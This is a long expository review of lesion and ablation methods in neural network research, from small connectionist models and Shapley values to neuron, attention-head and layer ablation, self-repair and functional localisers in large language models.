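One way to test lesion evidence is to work out what every unit does before removing any. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, did this with a rule-and-exception task devised by Bullinaria and Chater. The network had to copy a string of eight binary digits, but flip the last three if the string began with 0000 or 1111. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 follow the copying rule and 32 follow the exception. Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each and silenced the units one at a time.

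In a typical network, about five lesions harmed the exception more than the rule and about four did the reverse, which is a double dissociation. Medler and colleagues examined the units of one network. Three responded specifically to the exceptional strings, and removing any of these raised the error rate on exceptions by 31 to 50 percentage points more than on the rule. Ten others each encoded a single digit of the input, and removing any one of nine of these harmed the rule more, by 25 to 43 points. The last three units had no interpretable role, and removing them did little or no harm. In this network, the lesions alone would have given a roughly correct account of what the units did.

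Lesions were more misleading in a network for judging logical arguments, where they made two hidden units look specialised when only one was. Removing unit 5 caused 192 errors, all on "if … then" arguments, and removing unit 6 caused 192 errors, all on "not both … and" arguments. Despite this apparent double dissociation, only unit 6 was specialised, while unit 5 responded to both kinds of argument. The lesion didn't reveal unit 5's second role, presumably because other units could carry that information without it.

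Medler and colleagues therefore take a position between Plaut's and the traditional one. They found that lesions had selective effects only where the network had developed some functional localisation, and that even these effects were often a poor guide to what the removed unit did. Their conclusion also depends on the type of network. When they trained a second logic network whose units used a different activation function, the average lesion caused 194 errors, compared with 121 in the first network. In the second network, units with more clear-cut responses no longer caused a predictable number of errors when removed.

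Researchers can check lesion results against recordings of activity in the intact network, but the two methods can disagree. Thomas, Purser and colleagues, in *Are imaging and lesioning convergent methods for assessing functional specialisation?*, compared them in a network that produced the past tenses of verbs. A direct route connected its input to its output, and an indirect route passed through 20 hidden units. Damage to the direct route mainly harmed regular verbs such as "walk", and damage to the indirect route mainly harmed irregular ones such as "go". The total activity in each route, which is roughly what a brain scan measures, did not show the same division. That division appeared only when Thomas and colleagues compared the detailed patterns of activity across the hidden units.

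They also found that as lesions become more severe, the network's output depends less on the verb it receives and more on the resting level of its units without input. A verb whose correct past tense happens to resemble this default output could seem to survive the lesion, even though the network no longer processes it.

### How training data shape a deficit

Guest and colleagues found that cutting an object-naming network's connections had different effects after training on two similar sets of items, and also looked for the cause. The network had a central hub of units connected to separate groups of units for names, visual features and verbal descriptions. Other researchers had earlier used it to explain why people who have had herpes encephalitis often lose knowledge of living things in particular, while people with semantic dementia lose knowledge more evenly. These researchers proposed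 that encephalitis distorts the brain's representations, like adding random noise to the network's weights, and that dementia dims them, like cutting its connections.

Guest and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the number of features each animal had in the two sets of training items, about 42 in the first and 36 in the second. Artefacts had similar numbers in both. When they raised the number of animal features in the second set, the network behaved as it had with the first. Having more features makes an item more robust to the loss of connections, but animals also resemble one another, which makes them easier to confuse. Cutting connections harmed the network's performance on animals and artefacts equally only when these two effects balanced.

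They also questioned whether cutting connections dims anything. Nearly half of the trained weights were negative, so a random cut removed about as much inhibition as excitation. Multiplying all the weights by a factor below 1 is closer to dimming. With the second set of items, this impaired performance on artefacts more than on animals.

Different kinds of damage can have the same effects. In the reading network, cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to the weights all caused the same deficits. The same was nearly true of the second network that Guest and colleagues tested, which had learned to make tea and coffee. Its errors still depended on what it had learned, however. After mild damage, it tended to leave out steps when making coffee and to add unnecessary ones when making tea. Those were the only two long tasks it knew, and only coffee involved cream, so it left out the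 cream if it drifted from coffee into tea and added cream if it drifted from tea into coffee. With a larger repertoire, it might well have made different errors after the same lesion.

### Removing parts in combination

Shapley values, which can reveal components that have backups, come from game theory. In the 1950s the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, and neuroscientists have adapted his method to divide credit for a network's performance among its components.

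Let *v*(*S*) be the network's score when only the components in the set *S* are intact. A researcher removes all the components one after another, in some order, and notes how much the score drops when component *i* goes. The Shapley value of *i* is its average drop over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(intact components just before *i* is removed) − *v*(those components without *i*)]

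Suppose two units are redundant, so that the network scores 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Removing either unit alone does not lower the score, but a unit's Shapley value is the average drop caused by its removal across both possible orders of removal. Removing unit 1 first lowers the score by 0, because unit 2 still works. Removing it second lowers the score by 1. Its Shapley value is therefore (0 + 1)/2 = ½. The same holds for unit 2, and the two values add up to the network's full score of 1.

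Shapley values can't distinguish two redundant units from two units that the network needs together. If the network needs both, removing either one lowers performance by 1 and then removing the other has no further effect, so each unit has a value of ½, just as it would if the two were redundant. To tell the two cases apart, researchers calculate an interaction term by taking the value of the pair as a single component and subtracting the value that each unit has when the other is already missing. A negative result indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the units work together.

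| | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing one unit | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction term | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

A group of neuroscientists compared single and multiple lesions in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played the arcade game *Space Invaders*. They produced the network by simulated evolution, which altered its wiring as well as its weights. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a typical human. The researchers removed each neuron and each connection individually, then estimated Shapley values from combined lesions. Because there are more than two quadrillion possible combinations of missing connections, they used a random sample of removal orders.

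The most damaging single lesion cut a neuron's connection to itself. But removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections including that one, hardly affected the score.

The team resolved the contradiction by tracing the network's activity. The neuron stood for "no action". One input constantly excited it, and its inhibitory connection to itself kept it quiet. Without that inhibition, the neuron's activity built up until, after about 150 time steps, it overrode the neurons for moving and firing, and the player froze. Cutting the input as well prevented this. Evolution had left a harmful connection in place and added a second one that cancelled it. Neurologists call a similar phenomenon the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion restores an ability that the first one took away.

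Shapley values pointed to both parts of this mechanism. The self-connection had the highest value of any connection, and the harmful input had a clearly negative value, which the single lesions had not revealed. The "no action" neuron ranked as the most important neuron, although the network plays just as well when only that neuron is removed. A high Shapley value therefore doesn't mean that the intact network depends on a component, because the value averages the component's effect over many versions of the network with other parts missing, most of which would never exist in practice.

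The team also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons' activities. The lesions that disturbed these correlations most also lowered the score most. This agreement would have given false reassurance, because neither measure agreed with the Shapley values.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

The game-playing study was partly a response to an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording. In 2017 they applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Many lesions had no effect and many stopped all three games, but some stopped only one. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose removal stopped only *Donkey Kong* would count as specific to that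 game.

Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to one game. A transistor takes part in a simple operation that any program can use. If only one of the three games relies on a certain operation while starting up, removing a transistor that supports it will stop only that game. The lesion result is correct, but it depends on the choice of games as well as on the transistor. If a fourth game used the same operation, the apparent specialisation would disappear. Any claim that a component serves one ability is likewise limited by the range of tasks the researcher tested.

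Critics answered that a microprocessor is a poor stand-in for a brain. A single wrong signal can halt a microprocessor, whereas brains and trained networks tend to lose performance gradually, a property that Plaut and Shallice gave as a reason for modelling patients with networks. The test was also crude because it recorded only whether a game started. And a single transistor may be the wrong thing to remove. Lesioning whole registers or adders, which have distinct jobs, might reveal much more.

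These are fair objections to treating the chip as a model of the brain, but they do not show that single lesions are reliable in general. The *Space Invaders* network came from simulated evolution, had no designer to assign jobs to its parts and produced a graded score, yet removing its parts one at a time was still misleading. The objection about the size of the lesion is stronger, but choosing the right size requires knowing where the natural divisions are, and in a trained network investigators usually make lesions to find those divisions.

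### When divided wiring leads to divided function

Engineers can look for a network's natural divisions in its wiring, or impose some. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested how far this works in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using networks of two modules with 25 neurons each. Each module saw one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, chosen by whether they were both odd or both even rather than one of each. The task seems ideal for a division of labour, because each module can identify its own digit and needs to send the other only one bit, which says whether that digit is odd or even.

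Every neuron had connections to all the others in its own module, and Béna and Goodman varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between the modules. For this design, the usual measure of structural modularity is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

which runs from 0, when the two modules are fully connected to each other, to ½, when they are completely separate. One of their three measures of specialisation used ablation. They trained a small additional network to read a digit from the activity of both modules, then silenced one module and recorded how much accuracy fell. If only the first module carries information about the first digit, silencing the second should make no difference.

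Networks with *Q* above 0.4, which researchers would normally call highly modular, showed only weak specialisation. At *Q* = 0.4, about 11% of the possible connections between modules remained, roughly 69 in each direction, and these were enough for each module to learn about both digits. Specialisation rose sharply only as the number of connections approached its minimum.

A shortage of neurons had a similar effect. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules divided the work only when each had too few neurons to recognise both digits alone. If the two digits were usually the same, the modules did not specialise even under tight constraints, because knowing one digit was usually enough to know the other.

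Specialisation could also change while the network was processing a single pair of digits. Before the modules exchanged any signals, each carried information mainly about its own digit. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began communicating. It kept declining afterwards when Béna and Goodman added changing noise to the images, which gave the modules new information worth sharing at each moment. A researcher could therefore find that a module was a specialist if they silenced it early, but a generalist if they silenced it a few steps later.

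## Removing neurons, attention heads and layers from large networks

Lesion studies of large networks often start by measuring how much worse the whole network performs when researchers remove one or more parts. Most parts matter little, but a few matter enormously. Both results are easy to misread, partly because the rest of a language model can make up for a lesion.

### Single neurons in image classifiers

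*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) tested whether a unit's class selectivity, a measure of how much more strongly it responds to its top class than to the others, predicts its importance in image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues ablated units, compared the resulting harm to performance with each unit's selectivity, and found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the more selective feature maps (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across the image) mattered less, with a rank correlation of −0.428. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

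The 2018 review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* discusses experiments in which removing a single neuron usually made hardly any difference to accuracy. Ablation harmed networks that had memorised their training images much more than networks that had learned to generalise.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected to the use of overall accuracy. Removing one unit tended to seriously reduce accuracy on a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted that damage reasonably well. Overall accuracy barely reflects such damage because it averages over all classes. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes and a lesion lowers its accuracy on one of them by 40 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 points. Morcos and colleagues' finding holds for overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that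 selective neurons have no particular function.

Redundancy adds another difficulty. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a team whose single-unit ablations agreed with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. But when the team removed units cumulatively, it found signs that selectivity was useful.

### Attention heads and whole layers

In 2019, two groups, led by Paul Michel and Elena Voita, found that they could remove most attention heads from a transformer with little loss of performance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites both studies, along with later work that removed many whole attention layers, as evidence that language models are highly redundant.

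Researchers usually remove layers to make a model run more efficiently. One method compares a layer's input vector with its output vector. If the two are nearly the same, the layer has added little and is a candidate for removal. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) applies this method to attention layers and MLP layers separately, and notes that in models that generate text, attention layers can often be removed with little effect.

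Larger models tolerate more removal. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing 20% of Qwen3-32B lowered its average score on a set of standard tests from 72.1 to 71.1, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 65.4 to 63.0. With 50% removed, the larger model scored 66.5 and the smaller one 47.6. An optimisation procedure chose what to remove, so these losses are much smaller than removing the same amount at random would cause.

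Removing more layers lowers a model's accuracy further. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.8-27B, a 64-layer model, with a correction fitted on Wikipedia text to compensate for the missing layers. The model averaged 64.9% on five multiple-choice tests with 16 layers removed and 57.9% with 24 removed. Guessing would score about 35%.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on its position. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed the 80 layers in each of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B one at a time and measured perplexity, a standard score for next-word prediction. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Removing one of the first few layers raised perplexity above 10,000.

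Whether a layer is redundant depends on how performance is measured. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compared seven methods for choosing which seven of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers to remove. When the methods scored layers by their effect on perplexity, they selected ten different layers in total, four of which were common to every method. When they scored layers by their effect on the model's preference for correct answers to test questions, they selected fourteen, with one in common. Accuracy can miss other changes. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing attention layers changed how faithfully explanations of a model's answers reflected what had influenced those answers, and these changes did not track the changes in accuracy.

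Studies that repair a model after removing layers show that the remaining parts can do the work after some adjustment, but the intact model may still have relied on the missing layers.

### A few neurons that can wreck a model

Despite this redundancy, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that disabling a handful of neurons can make a whole model fail. They added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, repeated this 100 times, and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

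Removing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely impair each of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Removing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000 in Qwen2.5-72B and from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. The increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude that the paper's abstract mentions in the same sentence as a 72-billion-weight model occurred in Gemma-7B. After the lesion, three models with about 70 billion weights scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge.

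Qin and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single activation in any of a model's weight matrices, which is broader than the usual meaning. Most of their critical neurons belong to the second matrix of an MLP layer, *W*ₒᵤₜ, and lie in the first or last few layers. Neurons in the matrices that feed the hidden units were much less critical. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the ten highest-ranked neurons in those matrices raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 16.5, and zeroing a thousand raised it to 498.

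Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing a single "super weight" from *W*ₒᵤₜ can severely damage a model's performance. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2025) studied models that take both pictures and text. Masking five neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B made it output only end-of-sentence tokens. Causing the same kind of collapse in InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, required masking at least 1,200 neurons, so models differ in how much they depend on a few neurons.

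### How redundancy and concentration coexist

The critical neurons themselves turn out to be partly redundant. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 |

A study that removed neurons one at a time would have classed all four as unimportant. Shapley values and interaction terms can detect this kind of mutual backup in small networks, but a large model has too many combinations to test without first narrowing down the candidates.

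Large networks are redundant in that many components' outputs overlap, so removing one at random usually changes little. But if all the later layers depend on the output of a few neurons, whatever the text is about, removing those neurons affects everything the network does.

It is less clear what these neurons contribute. Qin and colleagues suggest that they are bottlenecks through which information has to pass. A simpler possibility is that they hold a large, nearly constant value that later layers depend on, like the neuron in the earlier toy network that only cancelled a −5. This would fit the finding that the same neurons were critical for texts of every type and language tested. It would also fit the damaged Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity of 1.59 million. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so if it had merely lost all information, it could have scored about 128,000 by guessing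 evenly. The higher perplexity means that it was giving high probability to the wrong tokens, which suggests that zeroing these neurons sent misleading signals to later layers.

Qin and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Ranking neurons by the size of their activations did not find the critical sets, even when they masked a thousand neurons. They also repeated the lesions at three levels of numerical precision and got almost identical results, which rules out rounding errors but not unusually large activations. Mean ablation would be a better test because it preserves any constant level that later layers depend on.

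If removing three neurons ruins mathematics, programming and factual recall together, those neurons are not specific to any one of these abilities. The zero scores are also weak evidence about what knowledge remains. GPQA-Diamond, one of the seven benchmarks, consists of science questions with four options, so random guessing would get about a quarter of them right. A score of zero probably means that the damaged models no longer produced a recognisable answer. To connect neurons to mathematics in particular, a researcher would need a lesion that impairs mathematics but leaves the model able to read and answer questions.

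### The Hydra effect

Self-repair by later components can also hide the effect of a lesion. Kevin Wang and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 small in 2022. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it systematically in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

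A layer's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, here "baseball", with every other layer held fixed. Researchers can calculate it without ablating anything, because the residual stream is a sum and each layer's share of the final score can be computed separately. The *total effect* is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute their outputs.

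One would expect the total effect of losing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since a lesion removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. In most layers of Chinchilla, McGrath and colleagues found the opposite. To see why, they followed three steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the direct effect of every layer.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace one layer's output at the last token with its output from a different prompt. Repeat this with 15 different prompts, because the result varies a lot with the replacement.
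3. Record the direct effect of every layer again, and add up the changes in the layers after the lesion.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the two measures can differ. Each entry is a contribution to the score of the correct answer.

| Component | Intact | After the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Late MLP layer | −0.8 | −0.2 |
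| Everything else | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| **Score of the answer** | **4.7** | **4.1** |

The ablated layer had a direct effect of 2.0, but ablating it lowered the score by only 0.6. The later attention layer contributed 0.8 more, and the late MLP layer, which had been lowering the score, lowered it by 0.6 less. Together, these changes offset 1.4 of the 2.0, or 70%.

McGrath and colleagues found that a later attention layer increased its contribution to the favoured answer after a lesion, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found that MLP layers, which normally lower the favoured answer, did so less after a lesion. They called this lowering "erasure". In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the loss. Increases in later attention layers accounted for more of the recovery after early lesions, while reduced erasure accounted for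 nearly all of it after lesions at layer 23 of 32.

When GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary giving an apple to John, three "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the model's margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had increased their combined direct effect from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held these eight at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the lesion, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

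### Partial, noisy and sometimes excessive repair

Factual prompts are a narrow test, and removing an entire layer is a drastic lesion. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads and used ordinary text from the data that models train on, including a million tokens for the Pythia models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the ablated head's direct effect)

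If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In many models, removing an attention head from the later layers led to self-repair, in which the components after it compensated for the loss. The repair was almost never complete on average, and it varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes overcompensated, so that the model predicted the next token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of these results.

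They did identify two partial mechanisms. One is the final normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by a number *S*, proportional to the stream's overall size, before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller too and every remaining contribution is magnified:

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × (original score) + (*S*/*S*′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

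Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output in response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as only a rough indication. How often the stream shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream shrank every time they replaced the head's output with zeros and about 91% of the time when they replaced it with the head's output from other text.

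The other mechanism is erasure by individual neurons. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons for more than 16% of the tokens.

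Because of self-repair, a single ablation can understate what a component normally does. The total effect shows whether the model can work without the component, but not how much the component contributes when the model is intact. Rushing and Nanda think this is manageable for researchers who only want to find a circuit's main components, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

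Single ablations also understate the importance of backup heads, which do little until another component fails. Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the three name-mover heads, then ranked heads by the increase. This ranking placed a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for chance. To use this method, a researcher must already know which primary components to remove.

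### Why self-repair arises

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would produce it. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backup components. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout cannot be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training updates occasionally break components and that networks become robust to this "natural dropout", but they had no direct evidence.

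Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by iterative inference, in which each layer takes the current state of the residual stream as a draft answer and reduces its remaining error. If an early head fails to copy the name, a later head can correct the error. As evidence, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output back into its input, as expected if it corrects only the remaining error. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also began copying names when they received the input that the name-movers normally get. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, and many known circuits need several different steps in a fixed order, so iterative inference can explain only some of the cases.

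A more recent proposal is that most self-repair isn't a response to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about the answer, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

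contribution = *own* + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes without any signal from the core, and γ is how strongly it depends on that signal. A component with *own* = 1 and γ = −1.5 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, so it opposes the right answer. When the core's signal is zero, it contributes +1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though in an ordinary ablation study it would look like a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

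Of the 81 components, 68 depended reliably on the core, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well, whereas a component that stayed inactive until the core failed would have produced a flat line followed by a jump. The weights alone, before any lesion, partly predicted how strong the dependence was. Seven of the ten testable heads in the GPT-2 small circuit followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

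Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their backup heads responded more as they removed more of the name-movers. The response also depended on which heads they removed, not just on how much damage the removal did. When they removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage, their method could no longer pick out the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a vision model that combines attention with another type of layer.

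Rescaling seems less important in these experiments than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to it, but they reversed the core's signal, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head usually does. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of their increased effect.

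The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". That selection may have favoured counterweights, so the share of 52 in 68 may not hold for components in general. The theory describes how compensation works but doesn't explain why training produces so many components that oppose the right answer in an undamaged model.

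## Lesions that impair one capability and spare others

To link components to one capability, researchers look for lesions that impair it but leave others largely intact. They usually choose which components to lesion by comparing the network's activity on closely matched inputs that require different capabilities.

### Small networks trained on several tasks

Neural networks can develop separate parts for different capabilities without anyone designing them to. Han and colleagues cite two examples from networks much simpler than a language model. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. The networks developed groups of neurons that were each active during only one task. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural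 networks* (2022), Dobs and colleagues trained image networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks developed a separate subnetwork for each.

In *Are neural nets modular?* (2021), Csordás and colleagues looked for modules by learning a mask that keeps some of a network's weights and sets the rest to zero. They optimised the mask so that the network still performed one chosen task with as few weights as possible. The surviving weights are a candidate module for that task, and comparing the masks for two tasks shows how many weights the tasks share. One weakness is that the procedure searches for any small set of weights that can perform the task, which may not be the set that the intact network relies on.

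Han and colleagues suggest that training might separate different abilities because sharing neurons can cause two problems. When the same neurons carry two kinds of information at once, the signals can interfere with each other, and a weight change that improves one ability may damage the other. Brains have a further reason to specialise, because active neurons use energy. Ordinary language model training doesn't penalise active neurons, so if language models specialise too, specialisation can't depend on saving energy. However, two tasks that need the same operation, such as copying a name from earlier in a text, can share the neurons that perform it.

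### A localiser borrowed from neuroscience

To find the language areas in a particular person's brain, neuroscientists use a test called a localiser. They scan the person reading sentences and then reading lists of made-up words, and keep the regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same test to language models, with 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They scored each unit by its *t*-value:

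*t* = (mean response to sentences − mean response to non-words) / √(*s*₁²/240 + *s*₂²/240)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's responses to the two kinds of text, so a high score means a consistently stronger response to sentences. A "unit" in this study is one entry of the residual stream after a given block, not a neuron in an MLP layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, so it has 131,072 units.

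Removing the top 1% of these language units severely impaired the language of all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued "jumps over the lazy dog", and most of them still did so after losing the same number of randomly chosen units. Without its language units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Even a lesion of 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while random lesions of that size had almost no effect.

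These lesions show that the units matter, but not that they matter only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task posed in words. People with severe language loss, by contrast, may still calculate and reason. The model's failures could also mean simply that the lesion broke it.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) objects that a localiser may pick up units because their values are large, and that zeroing them would then do harm that has little to do with language. Some units in a language model have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing those values imprecisely severely harms performance. The *t*-value offers some protection because it divides by the spread of a unit's responses,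 so a unit doesn't score highly just for being large. But a very large unit with a consistent difference between conditions would still qualify, and a random 1% of units would contain few like it, so the comparison with random lesions doesn't show whether the harm is specific to language.

The localiser worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed two more from neuroscience:

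- For demanding reasoning, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. In people, this contrast reveals the Multiple Demand network, a set of brain regions that become more active as a task gets harder.
- For reasoning about other minds, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story involve something that misrepresents the world, but only a false belief is in somebody's head.

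If the first set of units supports demanding reasoning, removing it should harm performance most on the hardest mathematics questions. Only three of ten models showed this pattern clearly. In four of ten, removing the units identified by the second test specifically impaired answers about what characters in a story believed.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, had more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion weights, and compared lesions to the most responsive 1% of units with lesions to random units and to the least responsive units. Across six benchmarks, removing the most responsive units did not do significantly more harm than the controls. On a set of competition mathematics problems, removing the least responsive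 units did significantly more harm. Lesions to the mathematics units also impaired performance on three tests about other people's beliefs more than lesions to the belief units did.

Jamaa and colleagues think the localisers may be too narrow, since theirs for arithmetic covered only addition and subtraction. They also suspect that the output of each block is too coarse a place to look. Zeroing units may also be part of the problem, because entries of the residual stream can be negative. Zero therefore isn't an "off" position, and a unit with a strongly negative value might count as barely active while still carrying a signal. Whatever the cause, a stronger response during a task was a poor guide to which units mattered for performance on it. Thomas and colleagues found a similar mismatch between units' activity and the effects of lesioning them in a much smaller network.

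### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits that carry out different tasks, rather than using localisers. They asked whether *formal* linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) relies on different circuits from *functional* competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). Neuroscientists have argued that the human brain separates the two.

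They chose five tasks of each kind. The formal ones were subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, the use of words like "ever" that need a negative context, category names ("Roses are a type of flower") and the plurals of invented words. The functional ones included tracking which object is in which box, picking a year later than 1842 and naming capital cities. In each of five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they ranked the connections between components by estimated importance and kept the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the model's performance on a task. They then compared pairs of circuits:

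overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one of them)

Circuits of the same type overlapped little more than circuits of different types, so the low overlap between formal and functional circuits is weak evidence that they are separate. The median overlap was 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit, 0.15 between two formal circuits, and 0.11 between two functional ones. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by their patterns of overlap, the groups did not follow the formal–functional divide. These models had no single block of connections that served grammar in general.

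The maximum possible overlap score is lower when circuits differ in size. The circuit for subject–verb agreement used 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for a question about coloured objects used 3.00%. Even if the second circuit contained all of the first, their overlap score could not exceed 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24. Low scores are therefore less striking than they seem. Nearly all of the overlaps were still well above what random sets of connections would produce.

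Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The divide reappeared by this measure, as circuits did better on other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type. The two results are compatible because some connections matter more than others. If two circuits of 100 connections each have 20 in common, their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. But if those 20 account for most of the effect on performance, each circuit may still manage the other's task fairly well.

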